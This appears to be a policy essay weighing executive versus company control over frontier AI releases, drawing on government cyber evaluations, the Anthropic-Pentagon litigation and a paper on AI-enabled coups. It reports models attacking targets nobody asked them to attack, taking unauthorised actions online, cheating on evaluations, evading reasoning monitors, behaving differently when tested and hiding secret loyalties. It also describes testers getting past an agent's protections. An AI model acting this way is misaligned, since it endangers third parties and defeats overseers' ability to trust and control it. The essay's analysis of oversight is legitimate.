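Verasight asked people for their "general view on AI safety disputes between the government and AI companies". One answer was that government should generally have the final say "even if AI companies disagree". Another favoured companies because they "understand the technology better than regulators". Respondents preferred government by more than three to one, even though only the answer favouring companies gave a reason. But they couldn't choose a court or an independent body, and "the government" could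 have meant Congress, a regulator or the president.

Verasight also found that 81% of respondents would let the federal government block an AI system "if it is found to pose a risk". That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the question covers only systems already found to be risky, and in the hard cases the company and officials disagree about the risk.

Anthropic's survey offered more choices, and independent experts got more than twice as much trust as the federal government. AI companies came last, a result that Anthropic, though an interested party, had no obvious reason to want. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, found a similar pattern in its survey. Respondents' three preferred bodies for deciding how advanced AI develops were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations,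 with companies fourth.

Trust in government also seems to depend on who runs it. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that by February, Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. A CBS News poll found that most Americans doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI, while Republicans were roughly divided.

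### From public authority to a president's discretion

None of these arguments by itself shows that the president should have the final say. OpenAI writes of "representative government", and Thompson names Congress alongside the president. A statute that set the criteria for blocking a model would give the people at risk a say through their representatives, and it would bind competing labs equally. If a president instead decides case by case under secret rules, voters have little to judge at the next election. Labs may also start competing for the president's approval.

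The external-cost argument is a reason for someone to correct the company's calculation, but a liability court or an independent regulator could do that instead of the president. Luckey's argument comes closer to justifying presidential control, because the president commands the armed forces, but Congress writes the laws on surveillance and funds the weapons. The president's authority over how soldiers use a model also doesn't obviously extend to whether a hospital or a software company may buy it.

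The executive's best claim to the last word rests on secret intelligence, because executive agencies collect it and can act on it over a weekend, which Congress can't. But this claim weakens with time, like the argument from urgency in the Fable 5 case, because a judge with a security clearance could read the same evidence within weeks.

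## Can the executive judge what a model can do?

Secret intelligence about an attacker is of little use to officials who don't understand the model the attacker wants. Judging a model involves measuring what it can do, which is mostly a technical job, and then deciding whether that makes it too dangerous to release. The decision depends on who might misuse the model, how well their targets can defend themselves, and what everyone else would lose by waiting. An agency can be good at measuring and bad at deciding, or the reverse.

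In spring 2026, two labs made different release decisions about models with similar hacking scores. On the hardest hacking tasks set by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, while OpenAI launched GPT-5.5. Sceptics of the alarm over Mythos point out that no cyber catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

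### How evaluators measure a model

A government evaluator gets the model from its developer, usually before release. Testers try to get past the model's safeguards and also run it with them weakened or removed, as CAISI does. In July, UK AISI switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber classifiers to measure the model's underlying capability, OpenAI later explained.

Government testers sometimes find problems that the developer missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on its user's behalf. CAISI's specialists had early access and kept testing it after the release. They found two previously unknown flaws, which at first looked useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. By combining the flaws with an attack on the AI agent itself, they got past those protections about half the time.

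Evaluators measure a model's capability by giving it tasks. UK AISI has 95 narrow cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty, each testing a skill such as finding a flaw in a program. It also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to combine many steps, as a real intruder would. Because a score means little on its own, testers give earlier models the same tasks for comparison.

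A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, or because the testers gave it poor tools or too little time. Specialists therefore try to draw out hidden ability, for example by giving the model better tools or letting it use more tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In UK AISI's April tests, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. Because a failure shows only that a model didn't do something under the test conditions, tests are better at identifying a dangerous ability than at establishing that a model is safe to release.

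### What UK AISI found in 2026

UK AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that ends with the attacker in full control. The institute estimates a person would need 20 hours to complete it. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

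The institute also built Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system, and Zero Energy, which simulates a research company with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The results below for the newer version of Mythos Preview come from Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and the Zero Energy counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

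| Range | Model | Runs in which the model finished |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

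UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first try. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

This doesn't mean the model can break into any well-defended company. The simulated network had automated protection but no security team to respond to an intrusion, and the testers had turned off the model's safeguards and one of Windows' standard defences. They had also misconfigured a router, which gave the models access to internal systems from the start. The comparison between models is more reliable because both were tested on the same network, where GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

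In September, UK AISI reported on whether GPT-6 Astra would attack targets nobody had asked it to attack. The tests took place in a simulation, again with the cyber classifiers off. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

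GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. Some of those attacks may therefore be due as much to the vague reply as to disobedience. It is more worrying that the model still occasionally completed an attack, though less often, after UK AISI had rewritten the instructions to spell out which systems were in scope.

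### CAISI's money, leaders and publications

The American testers have far less money than the British. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. That would put UK AISI's budget at around $80 million. IFP, a think tank that wants CAISI to grow, puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to put CAISI into law, thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has also told Congress that CAISI could use more resources.

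CAISI would need the money mostly for specialists who can design hard tests and interpret the results, and leading labs want to hire the same people. Computing is probably a smaller expense. A dozen runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost about $2,000 at the median price.

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, then replaced him during his onboarding with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science (The Daily Signal, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). Fall resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, who also runs CAISI's parent institute, temporarily replaced him (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). AP found that CAISI still had no permanent director in the autumn.

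Outsiders can no longer judge most of CAISI's work. In June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from his office, argues that publication helps America stay competitive. In July, a public joint assessment by CAISI and UK AISI found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability. CAISI also tested American models that summer, but the public did not learn what it found in them.

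UK AISI has published much more, including its own failures. Between 25 and 28 July, during 122 attempts at two of its cyber challenges, it found 19 instances of AI agents taking unauthorised action on the live internet, some aimed at real people and organisations. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. The unauthorised actions failed, and the institute knows of no harm. It runs such tests with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, according to its *Incident Report*. UK AISI is the better-funded testing body, but it still lost control of the models it was testing, much as OpenAI had earlier that month.

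Although CAISI has few resources, other parts of the executive branch may have the skill to judge these models. The NSA, which is helping to build the classified benchmark under Trump's June order, employs many experienced hackers. But it publishes no evaluations of these models, so the public can't tell how well it measures them.

### What the tests can miss

Officials have less time with a model than its developer does. Trump's order allows them up to 30 days. That is enough to run existing tests, since evaluators can make several attempts at once, but not to build a new range if the model solves the old ones. Building the Zero Energy range took five months. A developer can study a model throughout training and choose when to release it, although it also faces pressure from competitors.

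Officials also depend on the developer for access, and the version they test may not be the one customers get. Mythos Preview's success rate on The Last Ones doubled between the two versions UK AISI tested. After the Zero Energy results, OpenAI pointed out that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

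A developer doesn't have this problem with its own models, but it knows less about its competitors'. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the company makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. Government testers can compare several labs' unreleased models on the same tasks, which may be their biggest technical advantage.

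The remaining problems affect labs and governments alike. A model may behave differently if it works out that it is in a test, which UK AISI calls the main limitation of its September results. The model might behave well because it expects someone to be watching, or attack more freely because it concludes that nobody can get hurt. In April, UK AISI put an AI agent in one of its sandboxes, and the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who one of the human operators was.

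OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise treats awareness of being tested as a reason for caution about its results. OpenAI also admits that models like Astra could evade its monitoring of their written reasoning when told to. UK AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a score can overstate a model's ability unless someone checks how the model got it.

Tests also go out of date quickly. No model could complete UK AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them. Digital Watch gives a score several points lower for the same model, so GPT-5.5's lead of less than three points doesn't mean much. Tests that are too easy can also hide real differences between models. Irregular, a private testing company, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on short simulated network attacks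 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94%, but on longer scenarios they averaged 59% and 27%. Officials who saw only the scores for short attacks might have thought GPT-6 Astra was a minor update.

Some capabilities appear only after release, when users build better tools around a model or train it further. UK AISI tested removing dangerous biological data from an open model's training material and found that this worked, but that further training might undo it. Neither the lab nor the government can foresee everything users will try. A lab that hosts its own model can watch how customers use it, while officials usually have to ask the lab.

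Officials can catch what a lab has missed, as CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent shows. But the developer usually starts with more time and better access, so officials have to contribute something else to the decision.

### Does secret intelligence improve the decision?

Britain's response to the Zero Energy results shows what that might be. UK AISI measures what models can do, and DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report is "not intended to make policy recommendations". The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, used what it knows about real British networks to interpret the December results.

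Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, warned that the results didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own, given the security practices his agency commonly sees. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The NCSC probably knows British companies' defences better than OpenAI does, so the government had relevant knowledge that the lab lacked. But the NCSC could publish its conclusion without revealing any secrets.

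The executive also has knowledge that it must keep secret. An intelligence agency might learn that a hostile state has an agent inside a lab, which would be a reason to delay a release until the lab was secure. Or it might learn that a foreign military already has a comparable model, which would weaken the case for keeping the lab's model from American companies. A lab couldn't reliably discover either fact by itself, so the executive does have unique knowledge.

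But that knowledge is mostly about who might use the model or be harmed by it, and it gives officials little information about what the model can do. OpenAI did not need secret intelligence to place GPT-6 Astra at its "critical" level. Officials also need the skill to combine intelligence with evidence about the model itself. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that Trump chose his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton can see almost any secret the government has, but he previously worked as a federal prosecutor and a financial regulator, so he has to rely on others to tell him what a model can do.

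Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. UK AISI disclosed the misconfigured router in its Zero Energy test, so readers can allow for it. If officials made a similar mistake in a classified test and then blocked a model, the developer might never learn why the score was so high. Anthropic had a milder version of this problem in June, when it had to respond to evidence it had received only verbally.

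Secret evidence can also be badly wrong. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Although the Senate Intelligence Committee had access to the secret files, it didn't correct the record until 2004, more than a year after the invasion. It concluded that most of the assessment's key judgements were overstated or unsupported by the underlying intelligence.

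Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal advocacy group, told AP that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter requiring secrecy and executive discretion. He thinks officials should explain such decisions publicly. They could do much of this without exposing their sources, by publishing what a model achieved, under which conditions and how it compared with older models. UK AISI already publishes this information, but too late for a public debate before release. It published its September findings 25 days after OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, and the Zero Energy results about two weeks after the release of GPT-6.2 Astra.

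CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that the White House planned in October to bring in three senior CAISI officials, who would answer to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The move could give decision-makers better technical advice when they have only days to act. But Kratsios and Cairncross run the two offices that asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, so the testers would work for people who may already want a particular answer. UK AISI isn't independent of its government either, but it publishes its results, so outsiders have a better chance of noticing if ministers pressure it.

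## Could the executive use the power against critics or for its own ends?

Even officials who fully understand a model could use their power over it to punish a critic or reward a friend. The main American evidence comes from a dispute over Anthropic's work for the military. In August 2026 a federal judge found that the Trump administration had illegally retaliated against Anthropic, but four weeks later an appeals court upheld a closely related measure against the company.

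### The contract and its two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. From March 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, used a version made for national security customers. Anthropic's usage policy for that version allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines attack people without a human making the decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy, since it could neither see what the military asked the model nor switch the model off.

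These details come from the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The department had seemed comfortable with the restrictions. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it made an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

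That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei spent three months exchanging emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to make lethal decisions, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. For example, an agency may lawfully buy many kinds of personal data, which a model could combine into profiles of millions of people.

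On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. So the department did not invent the clause to trap Anthropic, though Anthropic was the supplier that refused it.

### From ultimatum to blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. This account comes from Anthropic's head of policy, but the government did not dispute it in court. Hegseth never used the act this way, so no judge has ruled on whether it allows him to.

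Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have forced even Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

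Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI Action Plan as a White House adviser, called this "attempted corporate murder". He accepted that the department could stop buying from Anthropic, but objected that the government had tried to wreck a company for declining its terms, which would make any AI business in America a worse investment. Ball later joined a brief supporting Anthropic in court, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

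The paperwork came after the announcement. Michael completed a four-page memo on the risk on Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the risk had grown because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

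More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about dealing with it. The company estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Anthropic had a strong incentive to give a high figure, but the government offered no evidence against the estimate.

### The department's case

Michael had some grounds for concern. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either of the two prohibitions. An officer with minutes to act can't wait for an executive to answer. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had asked a military software supplier about Claude's use in an operation. Amodei assured the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but a commander might still wonder whether the company would object to the next one.

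Palmer Luckey defended the principle behind these incidents, that elected officials rather than suppliers should decide how the military acts within the law. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Thayer (2026) makes the point more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that the military takes on operational uncertainty when a supplier it relies on "reserves control over lawful military uses".

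Amodei didn't contest the department's right to buy from another supplier, and he repeatedly offered to help it switch. But the principle doesn't explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude, or why a military contractor couldn't use it for unrelated commercial work. The principle also assumes that the law already settles which uses are acceptable, but Amodei's complaint about surveillance was that Congress had not yet considered what AI makes possible.

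### Two statutes, two rulings

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. It filed both challenges on 9 March. The laws are similar, but their differences decided the cases. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* is the source for the newer law's wording and the outcomes below.

| | Section 3252 (defence procurement law) | Section 4713 (Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018) |
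|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |

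In California, Lin held that section 3252 covers hidden acts such as planting malicious code. Openly insisting on a contract term is not such an act. By then the department had abandoned the main claim in Michael's memo, because the evidence showed that Anthropic could not access a model once the military had installed it. Government lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version. Lin replied that the department tests each new model and decides when to install it.

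Lin's finding of retaliation matters more for the wider question. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, a company must first show that its speech was a substantial reason for the government's action. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech. The department said that it would have, because Anthropic's refusal alone had destroyed its trust. Lin didn't believe this, because the same restrictions had applied for two years without complaint, and nobody in government had mentioned a supply-chain risk until newspapers reported the dispute.

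Lin also pointed out that the punishment came a day after Amodei's public statement. But Hegseth had set the deadline two days before Amodei spoke, so the timing is weaker evidence than it looks. Michael's memo is much stronger evidence, because in it he gave the company's conduct in the press as a reason for the designation.

Lin also faulted the government for giving Anthropic no notice or chance to reply before the measures took effect. She found that Michael had written the risk assessment while negotiating the contract, though the department's rules assign the assessment to its intelligence chief. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to ban contractors from all dealings with Anthropic. Lin rejected one of Anthropic's claims, that Trump's order to the agencies exceeded his constitutional powers.

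The D.C. Circuit had signalled a different view in April, when it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation during the case. In the order, quoted by MeriTalk, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military technology during a war. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

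Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September opinion, which Rao joined. He reasoned that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating the product, and that section 4713 does not require a bad motive. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that the law turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech and fair procedure claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

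The two rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested. Katsas said he had "no quarrel" with the California decision, which concerned a narrower statute. Lin was also judging a government-wide ban and a boycott by contractors, while the D.C. Circuit was judging an exclusion from the Pentagon's own work. A court could think the exclusion reasonable but the wider ban and the boycott vindictive. But the judges drew opposite conclusions about retaliation from much the same events.

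Katsas's reading gives officials wide discretion. Every leading lab trains its models to refuse some requests, so any of them might now count as a supply-chain risk if the Pentagon disliked the refusals. Anthropic says in its rehearing request that the law now "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. That description fits AI developers well, though "every" may be an exaggeration.

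Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). As of early December, the court was not known to have decided on the request. Lin's ruling still stood after the D.C. Circuit's decision, and no appeals court is known to have reviewed it. The government appealed her temporary March order, but both sides asked the appeals court in California to wait for the D.C. Circuit. In practice, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, while other agencies can still use it.

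### Would release decisions go the same way?

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about its choice of supplier and how soldiers and spies use a model, not whether the public may have it. Different officials handled the release decisions. The Commerce Department issued the Fable 5 directive in June and withdrew it within three weeks, which would be odd if the aim was retaliation. Two weeks after that directive, the White House had OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to approved customers. OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon contract that Anthropic lost, so it would have been an unlikely target if officials were using releases to punish critics.

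The administration also kept working with Anthropic. In April, while its lawyers were defending the designation, senior White House officials discussed collaboration on Mythos with Amodei, and news reports said the NSA had begun using the model. Lin took this as proof that nobody truly feared sabotage. It also suggests the administration's hostility had limits, at least when the government wanted Anthropic's technology.

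The case shows what officials were prepared to do when a company embarrassed them, though one case can't show how often an executive with a final say would abuse it. Some of the same people now have influence over releases, including Michael, who wrote the memo and is now vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force. At the July hearing in California, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. The lawyer would not say yes or no.

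A company would also find it harder to expose retaliation in an export order. Lin could compare the department's reasons with its own files, but the exemption in export law rules out most review of that kind. A lab that brought a free-speech claim might have to prove a hidden motive from a confidential letter of a few pages. Michael put his reason in writing, but most officials who want to punish a critic won't, especially after reading Lin's judgment.

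The Cato Institute's warning that an administration could go after a "woke" model is plausible, since Trump used that word about Anthropic in the post that banned it. The June order's test of hacking ability limits such abuse somewhat, because a model's politics shouldn't affect its score. But the test is classified, so a developer that suspected officials of moving the threshold would have trouble proving it.

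A lab may also censor itself before officials take any action. Amodei could refuse the Pentagon because military work was a small part of Anthropic's business. A lab whose main product is waiting for approval has far more to lose by criticising the officials who decide. Lin cited a brief by 38 people working on AI who feared that the measures against Anthropic would discourage open debate about the technology's dangers. If researchers keep quiet to protect a launch, the government loses the warnings it most needs.

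Favouritism is harder to detect than retaliation because the company that benefits has no reason to sue. An official might review a donor's model in a week and a rival's in a month, or put a friend's firm on the list of early customers. There is no public evidence that this happened in 2026, but the first GPT-5.6 customers were unnamed, so outsiders had little chance of finding any.

### When a leader no longer needs people

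Punishing a company is a much less serious abuse than using its models to take or keep power illegally. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, argues that advanced AI would make this much easier, even in an established democracy.

A coup needs soldiers who will follow orders and officials who will keep the government running, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow arrested the Soviet president and sent tanks into the city, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. If machines did those soldiers' jobs and obeyed whoever commanded them, a leader who controlled the machines would not need to persuade thousands of people.

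The paper describes three ways in which control could pass to a small group:

- Open loyalty. A head of state replaces soldiers and civil servants with AI systems built to obey him personally.
- Secret loyalty. Someone inside an AI project trains a model to serve him while it behaves normally in tests. Once models help to build their successors, the hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next.
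- Exclusive access. A few officials or executives have far better AI than everyone else for designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers.

Control of a powerful AI system could lead to a sudden takeover, using either the country's existing armed forces or robots and drones that the plotters have built. The takeover could also be gradual, with a leader using AI to watch opponents, sway elections and weaken the courts until nobody can remove him.

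Anthropic's prohibitions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance look less arbitrary against this background. Autonomous weapons would let a leader replace reluctant soldiers, and mass surveillance would help him find his opponents before they organise. That doesn't mean Hegseth wanted either for such a purpose. He asked for lawful uses, which would exclude a coup.

The argument depends on AI that can do almost everything soldiers and officials do, which today's models can't. They still need people to maintain equipment, guard buildings and supply electricity, and those people can refuse. The paper describes how a coup could happen but does not estimate how likely one is. Its gradual route seems the most pressing danger because it needs the least new technology. A government can already use AI for surveillance without robot soldiers.

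Davidson and his co-authors propose safeguards for labs and governments. Labs should write rules against helping with a coup into their models' training and their government contracts, and test whether the models obey. They should check models, training data and code for secret loyalties, and have security strong enough to stop their own executives from tampering. They should also share their most capable systems with several independent bodies to prevent exclusive access. Governments should buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. Legislatures need their own technical staff to oversee these safeguards.

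The D.C. Circuit's ruling is hard to reconcile with the first of these proposals. If a lab trained its military model to refuse any order to arrest members of Congress, then on Katsas's reading the lab would have manipulated the product, whatever its reasons, and the Pentagon could try to exclude it. The department could answer that it would never object to a model refusing an illegal order. But someone has to judge during the operation whether an order is illegal, and the department does not want a supplier's product to do that.

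### Are company leaders any safer?

A lab's chief executive could be dangerous with such a system for all the same reasons as a president, and in some ways he faces fewer checks. Voters can't remove him, no legislature controls his budget, and journalists can't use freedom-of-information law to get his emails. He also has the best opportunity to make the model secretly loyal to him, since his staff train it. Davidson and his co-authors count the leaders of AI projects among the people who might attempt a coup, and several of the safeguards they propose are meant to restrain those leaders.

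However, a company would face its own obstacles to seizing power. It has no army or police, its rivals have similar models, and the government can prosecute its managers. American presidents, by contrast, have had broad immunity from prosecution for official acts since a 2024 Supreme Court decision. A company's chief executive who wanted to take over a country would first have to get the company's systems into the armed forces or build weapons unnoticed, whereas a president already commands the forces and would only have to overcome resistance from the people in them.

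Each side is therefore a partial check on the other. Government can stop a company from building a private arsenal, and a company can refuse to help a government spy on its citizens, as Anthropic tried to do. The coup argument is strongest against letting either of them control the best systems alone. A power to block a release looks relatively safe if it also applies to the government, but it is far more dangerous if officials can keep using a model they forbid to everyone else. The June order leaves that possible because it sets no time limit on the partner stage.

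## Would the executive block a dangerous model?

Even an administration that never used its power against a critic could fail the public by approving a model it should have blocked. In June 2026 officials seemed unlikely to do that. The Commerce Department blocked Fable 5, which Anthropic considered safe to sell, and the White House limited GPT-5.6 to a short list of customers. By autumn, however, OpenAI and Anthropic were holding models back, while the president and his new AI chief argued against slowing down.

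### What officials gain by saying yes

A president gets credit for economic growth. Investment in AI data centres has sped up the American economy and lifted the stock market, according to WSVN's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, and the rising market has increased the value of better-off Americans' investment accounts. Anthropic joined that market on 19 November, when it raised $81.3 billion in what UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) calls the largest share offering in history. An order like June's would now cost public shareholders money within hours. But data centres have provoked bipartisan opposition in the places that host them.

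Officials also fear losing to China in AI. That is a strong reason to keep American labs training new models but a weaker one to approve a particular release, since a lab can stay ahead with a model it hasn't released. Military demand is also a weaker reason to approve a release, because the armed forces and intelligence agencies can use a model that the public can't buy. Releases still help both aims indirectly, because sales fund the next round of training.

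Short terms of office add to the temptation to allow a release. Trump leaves office in January 2029, so he would benefit from the growth a release brought now, while his successor would have to deal with a harm that took five years to appear. But a computer worm built with a new model could spread within weeks, and Trump would have to answer for it.

Fear of blame should make officials more careful, as critics say it does with American drug regulators. The law requires those regulators to approve each drug, so the public knows who let it through. The White House, by contrast, insists that companies alone make decisions about AI releases. If a model that officials had privately reviewed caused a catastrophe, they could say they never approved it. A formal final say would remove that excuse and might make the executive more cautious than it is now.

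### What six companies promised

That autumn, the administration responded to public worry about AI mainly by having the companies check themselves. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) describes the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

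The one-page document asks each company for four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should stop models from breaking into other systems.
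2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet and develop common standards. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", but nobody can enforce it in court, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* points out. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. The Accord states that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later.

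Some of the signatories were already taking these steps or had promised to. The outside audit may be the most valuable step, since labs otherwise assess their own work, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or specify a single way of testing. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, who reports to that company's board. The four layers call for problems to be fixed, but they give no official the power to hold a model back until they are.

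On 3 December the administration and the companies set some dates, according to CNA (2026):

- By 31 December 2026, each company forms its internal team, hires an external auditor and announces how it will put its internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, the companies have minimum standards for those controls. They will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

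Auditors could therefore be in place a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. The dates are still an improvement on the September text, because outsiders can now see whether a company has missed one.

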